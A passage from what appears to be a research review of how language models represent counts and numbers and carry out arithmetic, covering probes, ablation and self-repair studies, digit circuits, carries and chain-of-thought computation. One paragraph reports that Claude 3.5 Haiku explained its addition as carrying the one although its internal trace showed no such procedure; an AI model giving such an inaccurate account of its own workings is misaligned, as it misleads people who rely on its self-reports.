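T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats part of this work on models with public weights, using text wrapped to 150 characters. Ordered, curved paths appear in most of them, but the counts are harder to read than in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the best layer comes later:

| Model | Best R² of a linear probe | Layer | Variation in the first three components |
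|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

By a rough calculation, an R² of 0.868 over this range corresponds to a typical error of about 16 characters, and an R² of 0.791 to about 20. Yet Gemma-2-9B predicted 77.9% of the line breaks correctly, so it probably has more precise information than a linear fit recovers.

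Three dimensions capture most of the variation in the stronger open models, compared with six in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2, the path makes about one turn over the whole line, with a fitted period of roughly 155. A single slow turn separates neighbouring counts poorly, just as a circle of period 100 poorly distinguishes last digits. Finer structure might still exist in directions with little variation. The setups also differ, since T-Tech used one line width and Gurnee and colleagues used many.

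T-Tech also found features that peak at particular positions, spread over almost the full range from 0 to 149. This agrees with the overlapping ranges in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the replication is correlational. T-Tech did not remove anything or look for boundary heads, so the results support the curve more than the account of how heads combine.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide another kind of causal evidence in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. In their test, Llama 3.1 8B misplaced line breaks by 13.5 characters on average. They trained a small add-on to the model to bring its representation of character counts closer to an ideal helix, without using the correct break positions. This reduced the average error to 7.3 characters, while ordinary training on the correct breaks reduced it to 4.6.

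### Brackets, tables and the size of numbers

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in four tasks: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, positions in a table, and the size of written numbers. They used two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. For each task, they averaged the vectors for each value and measured how many dimensions the averages needed.

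One dimension captured more than 90% of the variation for bracket depth and for table columns. In Gemma-2-2B, bracket depth zero had its own direction and depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, so the one dimension mostly separated having no open brackets from having any. Indentation needed two or three dimensions, and table rows needed between one and four.

Bassi and Tomar found that written numbers needed four or five dimensions and that their averages showed no clear order. However, they sorted numbers from web text by powers of ten rather than exact values, so 100 and 999 had the same label. Their linear probes reached an R² above 0.93 on training examples but only 0.54 to 0.69 on new ones at the best layers, a sign of overfitting. The finding is therefore weak evidence against an orderly encoding, especially since Štefánik and colleagues used sine-wave probes to identify individual numbers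 in ordinary text.

In an experiment that resembles the test of reading a number twice, Bassi and Tomar took the three directions along which the averages varied most and swapped in the values from a token with a different label. Probe accuracy then fell sharply, from 92.6% to 43.4% for indentation in Gemma-2-2B, while swapping three random directions had almost no effect. This shows that the probes relied on those three directions, but not that the rest of the vector lacked the information. Testing that would require training a new probe on the rest. Bassi and Tomar also note that they measured what probes can decode, not what the models go on to write.

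### Scattered and concentrated information

Štefánik and colleagues found that the middle layers of most models concentrate information about a number in a small set of features, while the first and last layers spread it over most of the features the probe can use. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this pattern, but the text describes it this way twice.) The exceptions are OLMo 2 7B and the 15-billion-parameter Phi 4 model, where the information is more spread out in the middle layers too. The degree of concentration was unrelated to how well the models did arithmetic.

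They suggest that the last layer spreads the information across more features because it has to give every token a distinct score, and using more features makes tokens easier to tell apart. Middle layers don't have to score tokens directly.

Information can be scattered across a representation without being redundant. For example, a model could store 47 as its two digits, (4, 7), or as their sum and difference, (11, −3). The second version contains the same information as the first, but spreads each digit across both entries. Both entries are still needed to identify the number. If the model loses the −3, the remaining 11 fits 29, 38, 47, 56, 65, 74, 83 and 92 equally well.

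Concentrated information can still be redundant. The five frequencies of the modular addition network occupy only ten directions, but any four frequencies are enough when there is no noise. Štefánik and colleagues penalised their probe for using many features, which helped it read unfamiliar numbers but could also hide copies. If two features carry the same wave, the penalty favours using only one. The number of features the probe uses is therefore closer to the number it needs than to the number the model has.

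### When other components make up for a loss

Another line of research began with components whose removal affects a model less than expected. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of single attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer and made up for part of the loss. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause of such behaviour, though one might infer from Teplica's argument for redundancy that it is.

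Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's score with how much that score fell when the head was removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. This "self-repair" occurred across several model families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens.

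Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the effect to normalisation, which involves no second copy of anything. Before computing the scores, the model divides the final vector by a quantity S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head often makes the vector shorter, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains counts for more. If d is the head's contribution, and its removal takes all of it away, the score changes by

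(S/S′ − 1) · score − (S/S′) · d

With a score of 15, a contribution of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the change in score is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss.

Counteracting components can also hide the effect of removing other components. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined GPT-2 small on sentences that it should complete with a name. After the three heads that copy the name to the output were removed, two heads that normally lower the name's score accounted for 39% of the self-repair. They lowered the score less because the model was predicting the name less strongly.

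Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair in general. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect. Instead of just deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1, its normal value, through 0 to −1, its reverse. They measured how much each later component then contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted

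E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. A backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat until the signal becomes weak and then rise. Most components followed a straight line instead. Of 81 that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and for 52 of them the slope was negative. These 52 act as counterweights, which respond to the signal all the time, so their response to its removal needs no special repair mechanism. The lines also predicted intermediate strengths fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

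This is good evidence against a switch in the components tested, but those components were chosen for their links to words about truth, and backups in other tasks could behave differently. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) re-examined GPT-2 small, where earlier work had documented eight backup heads. When heads were ranked by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, a backup ranked above another head only 60% of the time. When they were ranked by how much more each one mattered after the three main heads were removed, the figure rose to 94%. Removing heads one at a time can therefore miss most backups, whatever mechanism drives them.

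### What the tests establish for numbers

These self-repair studies show that transformers can compensate for a loss when processing facts, names and general text, but not that they do so for numbers. The nearest parallel in arithmetic is Zhou and colleagues' filtering of GPT-2-XL, where removing waves from attention and the MLPs together lowered accuracy by more than the sum of the drops from removing them from each alone. Because this drop is in accuracy rather than margin, it could occur whether the contributions of attention and the MLPs overlap or simply add up.

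The effects of editing an encoding have been as hard to interpret as those of removing one. Todd and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as which month comes four months after June, with offsets of up to 95 months, and it answered 36.3% correctly. Training an add-on to sharpen the circles for the month and the offset raised accuracy to 73.3%, about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. But when they copied only the sharpened circles into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3%. Other encodings of the same numbers may have outweighed the new ones, the model may have finished using the circles before the layer where they were copied in, or the training may have helped by changing something else. The last explanation has some support, because copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement.

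Studies that read a number from separate subspaces have so far found better evidence that the subspaces have different roles than that they hold copies of the same information. In *Beyond the Readout*, for example, the two parts of the answer vector steer different digits. None of the number studies discussed so far measured whether two readings of the same number fail on the same inputs. The "@@" result suggests that they might, at least for character counts.

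Damaging the model as a whole is a less precise test of redundancy. Štefánik and colleagues deleted single layers that often spoiled a correct intermediate result in Llama 3.2 3B. The model became more accurate in four of six cases, and in one of them its accuracy on multiplication rose from 90.4% to 92.9%. An encoding of the operands must therefore survive the loss of those layers, but the residual stream would carry a single encoding past them just as well as several. Results from pruning, which deletes weights, and quantization, which stores them with fewer bits, are hard to interpret for similar reasons. A model that still adds correctly afterwards may have spare encodings, or it may have a single encoding with enough margin to tolerate the damage. If the model fails, it may have lost the ability to carry out a step of the calculation rather than its encoding of the number.

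The most informative removal experiment so far is evidence against a second complete encoding of numbers in GPT-J. When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the line and circles from the model's number vectors, addition suffered about as much as when they removed the whole vectors. If the vectors had contained another full encoding that the model could use, addition should have suffered less. Any redundancy in GPT-J's encoding of these numbers is therefore more likely to be among the line and circles themselves. For example, the line and the circle of period 100 both encode rough size.

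## How rough and exact parts combine in a single addition

To trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's MLP layers with tens of millions of features, units that each respond to one kind of input, such as a number ending in 6. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

### Two paths to 95

At the tokens 36 and 59, some features respond to the number itself, some to its approximate size and some to its last digit. Attention moves this information to the equals sign, where it follows two main paths:

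| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One operand | add something near 57 | add something ending in 9 |
| Both operands | near 36 plus near 60 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

The signals for "near 92" and "ends in 5" together activate features for sums ending in 95, which raise the score of the answer 95. A more detailed trace includes a third path of medium precision, which also conveys size. The two size paths overlap, so any redundancy in this calculation is most likely between them.

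The features for both operands work like entries in an addition table. They are necessary because a single unit of this kind can't recognise a sum directly. It adds up one contribution from each operand and becomes active if the total is positive. Its total inputs therefore satisfy

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

since both sides contain the same four contributions. A unit that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, although these don't make 5. Recognising a sum takes at least two steps: some units respond to particular pairs, and later ones pool the pairs that have the same sum.

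The Anthropic researchers tested the two paths by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Negating the features for an operand's last digit suppressed the whole last-digit path but left "near 92" mostly intact. Negating the features for rough size suppressed the size path but didn't affect the last digit. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would predict, and the researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits.

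Suppressing the "6 plus 9" features made the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if only a fairly good estimate of size remained.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They found no sign of that procedure in the trace and suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from written explanations, separately from learning to do it.

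The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text that contains no written sum, so the path is not specific to prompts that look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, for instance, the feature is active where a period of 38 or 39 minutes began at minute 6, so the next number should be 45.

The researchers list several limits of the method. It takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to the operands. The stand-in also reproduces the MLP outputs with a normalised error of about 22% in its largest version for this model. Even a perfect reproduction could compute the same outputs in a different way, which is why the interventions matter. But the interventions are coarse, because the researchers grouped features by hand, changed whole groups at once and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. Feature labels can also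 be wrong. The researchers first took a "6 plus 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature, and they noticed the mistake only because they could check the feature against every two-digit sum.

### How good the rough estimate has to be

Suppose the true sum is s, and the model has a rough estimate ŝ and the exact remainder r of s after division by T. The numbers with this remainder are T apart, and the one closest to the estimate is

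answer = r + T · round((ŝ − r) / T)

If the estimate's error is e = ŝ − s, the formula gives s + T · round(e/T). The answer is therefore correct whenever the estimate is less than T/2 away from the true sum.

For 36 + 59, T is 10, so the estimate has to be within 5 of 95. An estimate of 92 is close enough, since (92 − 5)/10 is 8.7, which rounds to 9 and gives 95. An estimate of 89 is too low, since (89 − 5)/10 is 8.4, which rounds to 8 and gives 85. The second estimate is only 3 lower than the first, but its answer is wrong by exactly 10. An estimate that misses by more than T/2 always causes an error that is a multiple of T, which is one way the errors of 10 and 100 common in language models can arise.

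The remainder, unlike the estimate, must be exact. If the model estimated 92 but took the last digit to be 4, it would answer 94.

This method also works without a separate signal for the carry. Adding the tens digits of 36 and 59 gives 8, so the sum is 85 or 95, depending on whether 6 + 9 carries a one. An estimate of 92 is closer to 95 than to 85, so the answer is 95.

If the errors of the estimate follow a normal distribution, the chance of a correct answer depends on how T compares with the typical error:

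| Typical error of the estimate | No remainder | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 68% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 38% | 79% | 99% |
| 3 | 13% | 26% | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | 8% | 16% | 38% | 68% |

If an estimate of a sum is typically off by 2, knowing whether the sum is odd or even helps only a little, but knowing its last digit is almost always enough to find the exact answer.

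A model can get this result by adding scores instead of rounding. Suppose the size path lowers a number's score by one point for each unit of distance from 92, and the last-digit path gives 20 points to every number ending in 5. Then 95 scores 17, 85 scores 13 and 92 scores 0. Strengthening the last-digit signal wouldn't increase the 4-point margin between 95 and 85, since both receive the same bonus. The margin over the nearest other number with the same last digit is T − 2|e|, so it shrinks as the estimate gets worse and reaches zero at an error of T/2.

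### Many simple patterns

The two paths are a summary of what many units do. Nikankin and colleagues proposed in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a small share of MLP neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. One neuron may respond when an operand or the result lies in a certain range, another when it has a certain remainder, and others to particular digit patterns or to two equal operands. Removing these neurons greatly reduced arithmetic performance but affected many other abilities much less. The trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku is consistent with this description and also shows how the patterns connect. Features for the operands feed into the addition-table features, which feed into features for the sum.

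The early results came almost entirely from prompts written in symbols. To see whether the same neurons serve other formats, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three base Llama models the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. For each format, they ranked the neurons by how much the answer's probability changed when they replaced a neuron's activation with one from a different problem. They then took the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats and ran two tests on Llama 3 8B:

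- In the knockout test, they replaced the activations of the shared neurons with average values. The score of the correct answer fell quickly as they included more neurons, while replacing the same number of random neurons had little effect.
- In the keep-only test, they did this to all the other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards. For addition and subtraction, about 100–500 neurons per layer recovered nearly all of the score.

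The keep-only test left attention and the first 16 layers untouched, so it shows only that the shared neurons are enough for the late part of the calculation.

Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that the model solved in one format and missed in another. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the additions and subtractions, and 80–85% of the multiplications. They conclude that such failures come from the state of the shared neurons rather than from the use of different neurons. The corrections support this less strongly than they may seem to, because the copied activations come from a run that was about to produce the right answer and may already encode it. Copying them would correct the output even if the failure lay earlier, for example because attention hadn't brought the right operands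 to the last position.

The neurons' roles also varied more across formats than their identities did. Only 54% of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same pattern labels in all three formats, and the average for the four operations was 31%. But the labels in any two formats overlapped by 75% on average, so the roles were similar even when they were not identical.

### Separate circuits for each digit

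Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, describe a different division of the work, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. They looked for neurons whose activation depends on the digits in one position. A neuron for the units should respond similarly to 157 + 431 and 767 + 211, because both contain 7 + 1 in the units.

To test the groups, they copied a group's activations from one sum into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units group alone controls the last digit, copying it from the second sum into the first should change 578 to 573. The table shows how often the model's answer to an addition changed in exactly the intended way:

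| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These models have a single token for each three-digit number, so the separation by digit can't come from the tokenizer. Most of the probability lost by the original answer went to the intended answer or was spread thinly over other numbers. But the groups aren't completely separate. Copying the units group in Llama 3 8B raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 percentage points, and that of an answer with both the units and the tens changed by 11 points.

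The groups are also large. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer belonged to one of them. Baeumel and colleagues tried several thresholds for membership and reported the best one for each group, which somewhat inflates the success rates.

The lower rates in Llama 3 70B could reflect redundancy, since copying a group of neurons would have less effect if other neurons held the same information. The selection method could also have missed more of the relevant neurons or layers in the bigger network. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

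The main experiments used only sums without carries, in which each digit of the answer depends on one pair of digits. This makes the swaps easy to interpret but leaves out the interaction between digit positions. Baeumel and colleagues report that, in a supplementary experiment, Llama 3 8B used the same mechanisms for sums with carries.

### Looking one digit ahead

A model that writes one digit per token has to anticipate carries. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann propose in *The Lookahead Limitation* that such models estimate the carry from the next pair of digits alone.

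When two numbers are added, let t be the sum of the digits in one position. The carry from that position is 1 if t is at least 10 and 0 if t is at most 8. If t is 9, the carry depends on digits further to the right. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the first digit of the answer is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, and the carry from the units makes the answer 402. A model that uses only the hundreds and tens digits can't determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

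To test the rule, Baeumel and colleagues gave Mistral-7B and two Gemma 2 models five sets of sums with different carry patterns. The models did well when the next pair of digits determined whether there was a carry, and had trouble when the tens added up to 9, whether or not a carry followed. Probes support the explanation. While the models were producing the first digit of a three-digit answer, a linear probe on their vectors identified the last digit less than 24% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and did notably better on the middle digit.

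More operands make the rule less reliable because the carry can take more values. With four numbers, a carry can be as large as 3, so the carry out of a position is uncertain whenever its digits add up to 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 or 29. For 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. Baeumel and colleagues found that the models' accuracy on the first digit fell as the number of operands grew and stayed close to the limit the rule predicts.

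Their predicted limits are probably a little too high. They treat all 19 possible values of t as equally likely, and so calculate that the rule gets the first digit right 97.4% of the time for two operands. But ten of the hundred possible digit pairs add up to 9, so with random digits the rule would be uncertain in 10% of sums and right about 95% of the time. For four operands, the same correction lowers the limit from 88% to 85%.

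This correction matters for Gemma-2-9B, which got the first digit right in 98.8% of two-operand sums. Even if all its errors occurred when the tens digits added up to 9, it would still have been right in roughly 88% of those cases. A model limited to one digit of lookahead would be right in about half of them. The rule therefore seems to describe a strong tendency rather than a fixed limit, at least for the largest of these models.

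A rough estimate of the sum's size could also explain part of the pattern. When the tens digits add up to 9, the sum is always close to a multiple of 100, so a rough estimate would often fall on the wrong side of it. Comparing sums such as 158 + 235 and 152 + 241 could separate the two explanations. Both equal 393, but the tens digits add up to 9 only in the second. If the models rely on a one-digit lookahead, they should make more errors on the second sum, whereas a rough estimate should cause errors equally often on both.

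The wrong answers give some evidence that size plays a role. For 246 + 155, which is 401, a model that wrongly starts with 3 tends to answer 391 rather than 301. Baeumel and colleagues interpret this as minimising the distance to the correct result. The number 391 is also the closest number to 401 that begins with 3 and ends in 1, so a size signal and a last-digit signal would together produce it after the wrong first digit.

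### The order of the layers

The layers in which information becomes readable give a rough timetable for the calculation. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained linear probes on all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct, using the vector at the last position before the answer:

| Information | Where it becomes readable |
|---|---|
| Form of the expression | early layers, near 100% by layer 14 for four-digit numbers |
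| Carries | from layer 14, near 100% by layer 19 |
| The sum, within a range of ten numbers | sharp rise around layer 16, near 100% from layer 19 |
| Separate digits of the sum | high and stable after about layer 28 |
| The answer token ranks first | layers 23–31 |

For the last row, Yan used the logit lens, which treats a vector from an earlier layer as if it came from the final layer and compares it with the output vectors. In one part of the paper, the answer to a sum most often reaches the top rank for the first time at layer 30, and in another part at layer 28.

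Yan describes four stages: recognising the form of the problem, computing, representing the result as digits and producing the output. Two of the probes, including the one for form, allow a simpler reading. The form probe had to distinguish between a + b, b + a and a + a, where a is larger than b. This required identifying the larger operand, so the probe may show that information about relative size arrives early.

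The probe for the sum chose among ten neighbouring numbers, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit. The probe's success at layer 19 therefore means that the last digit is already readable there under those conditions. The probes for separate digits did well only in later layers, but they had to work for sums of many sizes. Their later success may reflect this harder task rather than a later stage of computation.

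Other experiments found similar timing for the middle of the computation. In Llama 3 8B, Naganna and colleagues found that a linear probe first identified more than half of the answers at layer 19, whether the problem was in symbols, words or code. Interventions on a closely related model point to almost the same layer.

### August plus six

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model appears to convert August to 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Although models represent months on a circle with a period of 12, Llama does not appear to find the answer by moving six steps around that circle.

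They first searched for small parts of the vector at the last position that control a single quantity, such as the starting month. They trained each part so that copying it from one question into another changed the answer as if only that quantity had changed. Just before the MLP in layer 18, copying either the starting month or the number of months succeeded more than 95% of the time. After that MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and copying the result began to work. Weekdays, hours and plain addition followed much the same pattern. The circle for the resulting month did not appear reliably at this position until layers 22–25, so the model is very unlikely to have used it for the addition.

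Next, they copied the result between tasks. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered February. Such copies produced the predicted month about as often as the model normally answers correctly. When they copied the result from "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model answered 14. The vector therefore still distinguished sums such as 9 and 21 at this stage, although both correspond to September.

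The model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that it doesn't need to represent hundreds when it works with months. The T/2 condition supports the same explanation. If the copied part fixes only the remainder after division by 100, whether the answer is 14 or 114 depends on the rest of the vector, which comes from a different and possibly much larger sum.

The calculation relies on very few neurons in layer 18. When Feucht and colleagues switched off 28 of them, about 0.2% of the MLP in that layer, accuracy on plain addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they kept these 28 and switched off the rest of that MLP, accuracy was still 86%. Most of the errors in this second test came from sums of two large numbers, and they think they may have missed neurons with long periods.

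The 28 neurons form clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each cluster responds periodically to the sum and writes to the directions of the circle with the same period. For 18 + 4, the combined output of the period-5 cluster points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5, even if no single neuron in the cluster does. Neurons in Llama multiply two weighted sums of their inputs, unlike the units in the earlier argument about 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. In the tasks with months, weekdays and hours, many of the 28 use one sum to read the starting value and the other to read the number of steps, so they can combine two numbers in a single step.

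Two neurons in the group signal whether the sum is odd or even. This signal is redundant because the last digit already determines parity, but switching off just these two neurons shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours. In the equal-weight vote of circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, removing the circle of period 2 reduces the right answer's lead over its neighbours from 2.88 to 0.88. The right answer still scores highest, but less noise is enough to cause an error.

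Feucht and colleagues also steered the model by moving its vectors to new positions on the circles they had found in plain addition. This changed the answers about months, weekdays and hours as predicted, but they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. As with Levy and Geva's digit edits, the need for such a large change suggests that other information in the vector counteracts it.

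Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, an account of this work for a general audience, calls the method an efficient reuse of existing machinery. The method may also explain a result from Todd and colleagues, who copied sharpened circles for the month and the offset into the same model but barely improved its answers. If the model adds with base-ten circles, a better circle for months wouldn't help much with the addition.

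### Whether the accounts conflict

Most of these accounts divide the same process into different units. A neuron that responds to results with a particular remainder follows one of Nikankin and colleagues' simple patterns, and it can also belong to one of Feucht and colleagues' clusters. The Anthropic researchers say that their two paths are essentially high- and low-precision versions of the separate periodic calculations that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. They add that some important features, such as one for results beginning with 95, don't fit a periodic description.

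The disagreement over how many neurons are involved is smaller than it looks, because the studies counted different things. Feucht and colleagues counted neurons in one layer that write strongly to a small part of the vector. Baeumel and colleagues counted neurons whose activity depends on a digit, and many such neurons can have little effect on the answer.

Accounts differ on how models handle the carry. In the two-path account, rough size decides between 85 and 95. In an account that treats digits separately, the tens group needs a signal that 6 + 9 carries a one. Yan's probes could read carries by layer 19, but that doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

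Replacing the "6 plus 9" signal in 36 + 59 with the "6 plus 0" signal would better test whether a model adds digit by digit or relies on rough size. The new last digit would be 6, with no carry. A model that adds digit by digit and gets its carry from this signal should answer 86. A model that relies on rough size should answer 96, the number ending in 6 that is closest to the rough estimate of 92. Lindsey and colleagues used the "9 plus 9" signal as the replacement in the citation example, which can't distinguish the two methods because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a one.

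Different models may also use different methods. A model that writes 95 as one token can combine all its evidence at once, while a model with single-digit tokens has to output the 9 before the 5.

### Where wrong answers arise

The model sometimes finds the right number but still gives a wrong answer. For questions about months that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", Feucht and colleagues copied the vector for the intermediate result into a plain sum. In 63% of these interventions, the model produced the correct total (30 in this example). In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the model itself turned the copied vector into a number.

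*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* similarly reports that, in three-digit addition, probes could recover both the model's answer and the correct answer from its vectors, even when the two differed. Small classifiers trained on the vectors also predicted whether the model was right with over 90% accuracy. Finding both answers in a vector suggests that the model selected the wrong one at a late stage. But the probes may have done part of the addition themselves, so some of these errors could have arisen earlier. The classifiers' accuracy doesn't show where the errors arose either, since they could predict errors by detecting which sums are hard.

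In the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model from *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026), however, a probe could read the last digits of the operands but could barely read the last digit of the sum. On its face, this seems to contradict the account in which a last-digit path finishes its computation before the answer appears.

If the sums were long, there may be a simpler explanation. Their last digit would come in a later token, and the model might not calculate it until then. Mistral and Gemma 2 also contained little information about the last digit while they were writing the first. A probe at the position just before the last token of the answer would test this. If the probe couldn't find the last digit there even though the model answered correctly, the model would have to either encode the digit in a form that a linear probe can't read or calculate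 it without the remainder path found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Barman and colleagues also found that models trained on addition are almost perfect on numbers of the lengths they were trained on, but their accuracy drops sharply on longer ones. A remainder path for the last digit should in principle work at any length, because the last digit of a sum never depends on the digits before it. But the T/2 condition becomes much harder to meet as numbers get longer. For a ten-digit sum, an estimate within 5 of the right answer has to be accurate to about one part in a billion, so a method that combines one rough estimate with one last digit can't work for long numbers. The model has to split them into shorter pieces and compute the carries between them.

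## Intermediate values in calculations of several steps

To work out (36 + 59) × 7 without writing anything down, a model can first find 95 and then multiply it by 7 to get 665. The 95 is an intermediate value, the result of one hidden step and the input of the next. If the model represents it only approximately, the next step can magnify the error.

### How errors spread

Multiplying an intermediate value by k also multiplies its absolute error by k. If the correct value is 95 but the estimate is 92, multiplying by 7 gives 644 instead of 665, so the error grows from 3 to 21. The relative error stays at about 3%, but an exact answer depends on the absolute error. Adding or subtracting an exact number leaves the error at 3, though subtraction can make it large relative to the result. For example, 95 − 90 is 5, while 92 − 90 is 2.

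Remainders pass through addition and multiplication without any loss. Suppose a and b leave the remainders r₁ and r₂ after division by T, so that a = r₁ + Tm and b = r₂ + Tn. Then

a + b = (r₁ + r₂) + T(m + n)

a × b = r₁r₂ + T(r₁n + r₂m + Tmn)

The last term on each line is a multiple of T, so the remainder of the result depends only on r₁ and r₂. A model that has computed only the last digit of 36 + 59, which is 5, can still compute that the product ends in 5, because 5 × 7 = 35.

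Division breaks this rule. The numbers 20 and 30 both end in 0, but half of 20 ends in 0 and half of 30 ends in 5. Adding T to a number adds T/d to its quotient by d, and T/d is not a multiple of T. To find the last digit of a half, a model needs the number's remainder after division by 20, and in general it needs the remainder for Td. (Division by 3, 7 or 9 is an exception when it comes out exactly. For example, 12, 42 and 72 all end in 2, and a third of each ends in 4.)

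The result also depends on when the model combines the rough estimate with the last digit. If it multiplies the estimate of 92 first, it gets 644, and the closest number ending in 5 is 645, which is wrong by 20. If it first combines 92 with the last digit, it gets 95, which removes the error before the multiplication. If the estimate of the sum is typically off by 2, combining before the multiplication gives the right answer 99% of the time. Combining afterwards gives it only 28% of the time, because the multiplication increases the typical error to 14.

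A written chain of thought restores exact values automatically. Once the model has written the token 95, the next step can start from that token's embedding, which is the same however imprecise the vectors that produced it were. The model may still write a wrong token, but small errors in those vectors don't build up from one step to the next.

### Used, unused or never formed

To calculate (36 + 59) × 7, a model might form 95 and use it to find 665. It might also form 95 but get the answer from another calculation. Or it might skip 95, for instance by adding 36 × 7 = 252 and 59 × 7 = 413, or by recalling the answer to a familiar combination of numbers.

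A probe can read a value at a position where the model doesn't use it, even when the model does use that value at another position. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country in which a city lies. The model has to identify the country but never writes it. At the last token of the prompt, a simple readout identified the country in 92–100% of cases from layer 12 onwards, yet replacing the whole vector there with one from another question had no effect up to layer 20. Replacing the vector at the city's name in the early layers changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82–84% of cases.

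The best arithmetic example of a used value is the hidden sum in calendar questions, such as the 14 (August plus six) that Llama 3.1 8B converts to February. Feucht and colleagues also measured how accuracy depends on the size of the hidden sum:

| Task | Sum within the first cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

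The conversion seems to be the harder step, since the model often had the right sum when it named the wrong month. The model was also poor at explicit problems modulo 7, 12 and 24. This may be because the last digit of a number such as 30 doesn't determine its remainder after division by 12, so the model has to work out how many twelves to remove. Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how it does this.

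### When sub-answers become readable

A model could in principle compute its answer before writing a chain of thought, so that the written steps play no part in finding it. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024; published in conference proceedings in 2026) tested this with problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", where B = 5 is a sub-answer and A = 6 is the answer. The model repeats each equation in its chain and solves it there.

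They trained a separate linear probe for every value, token position and layer, using 10,000 problems, and tested it on 2,000 others that shared no equations with the training set. The table gives the best accuracy at any position and layer for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Value | Before the chain | During the chain |
|---|---|---|
| A number given in the problem | 100% | 100% |
| A sub-answer, such as B = 2 + 3 | 50.5% | 100% |
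| The final answer after two steps | 17.9% | at least 97% |
| A value that the answer doesn't need | 43.7% | 23.7% |

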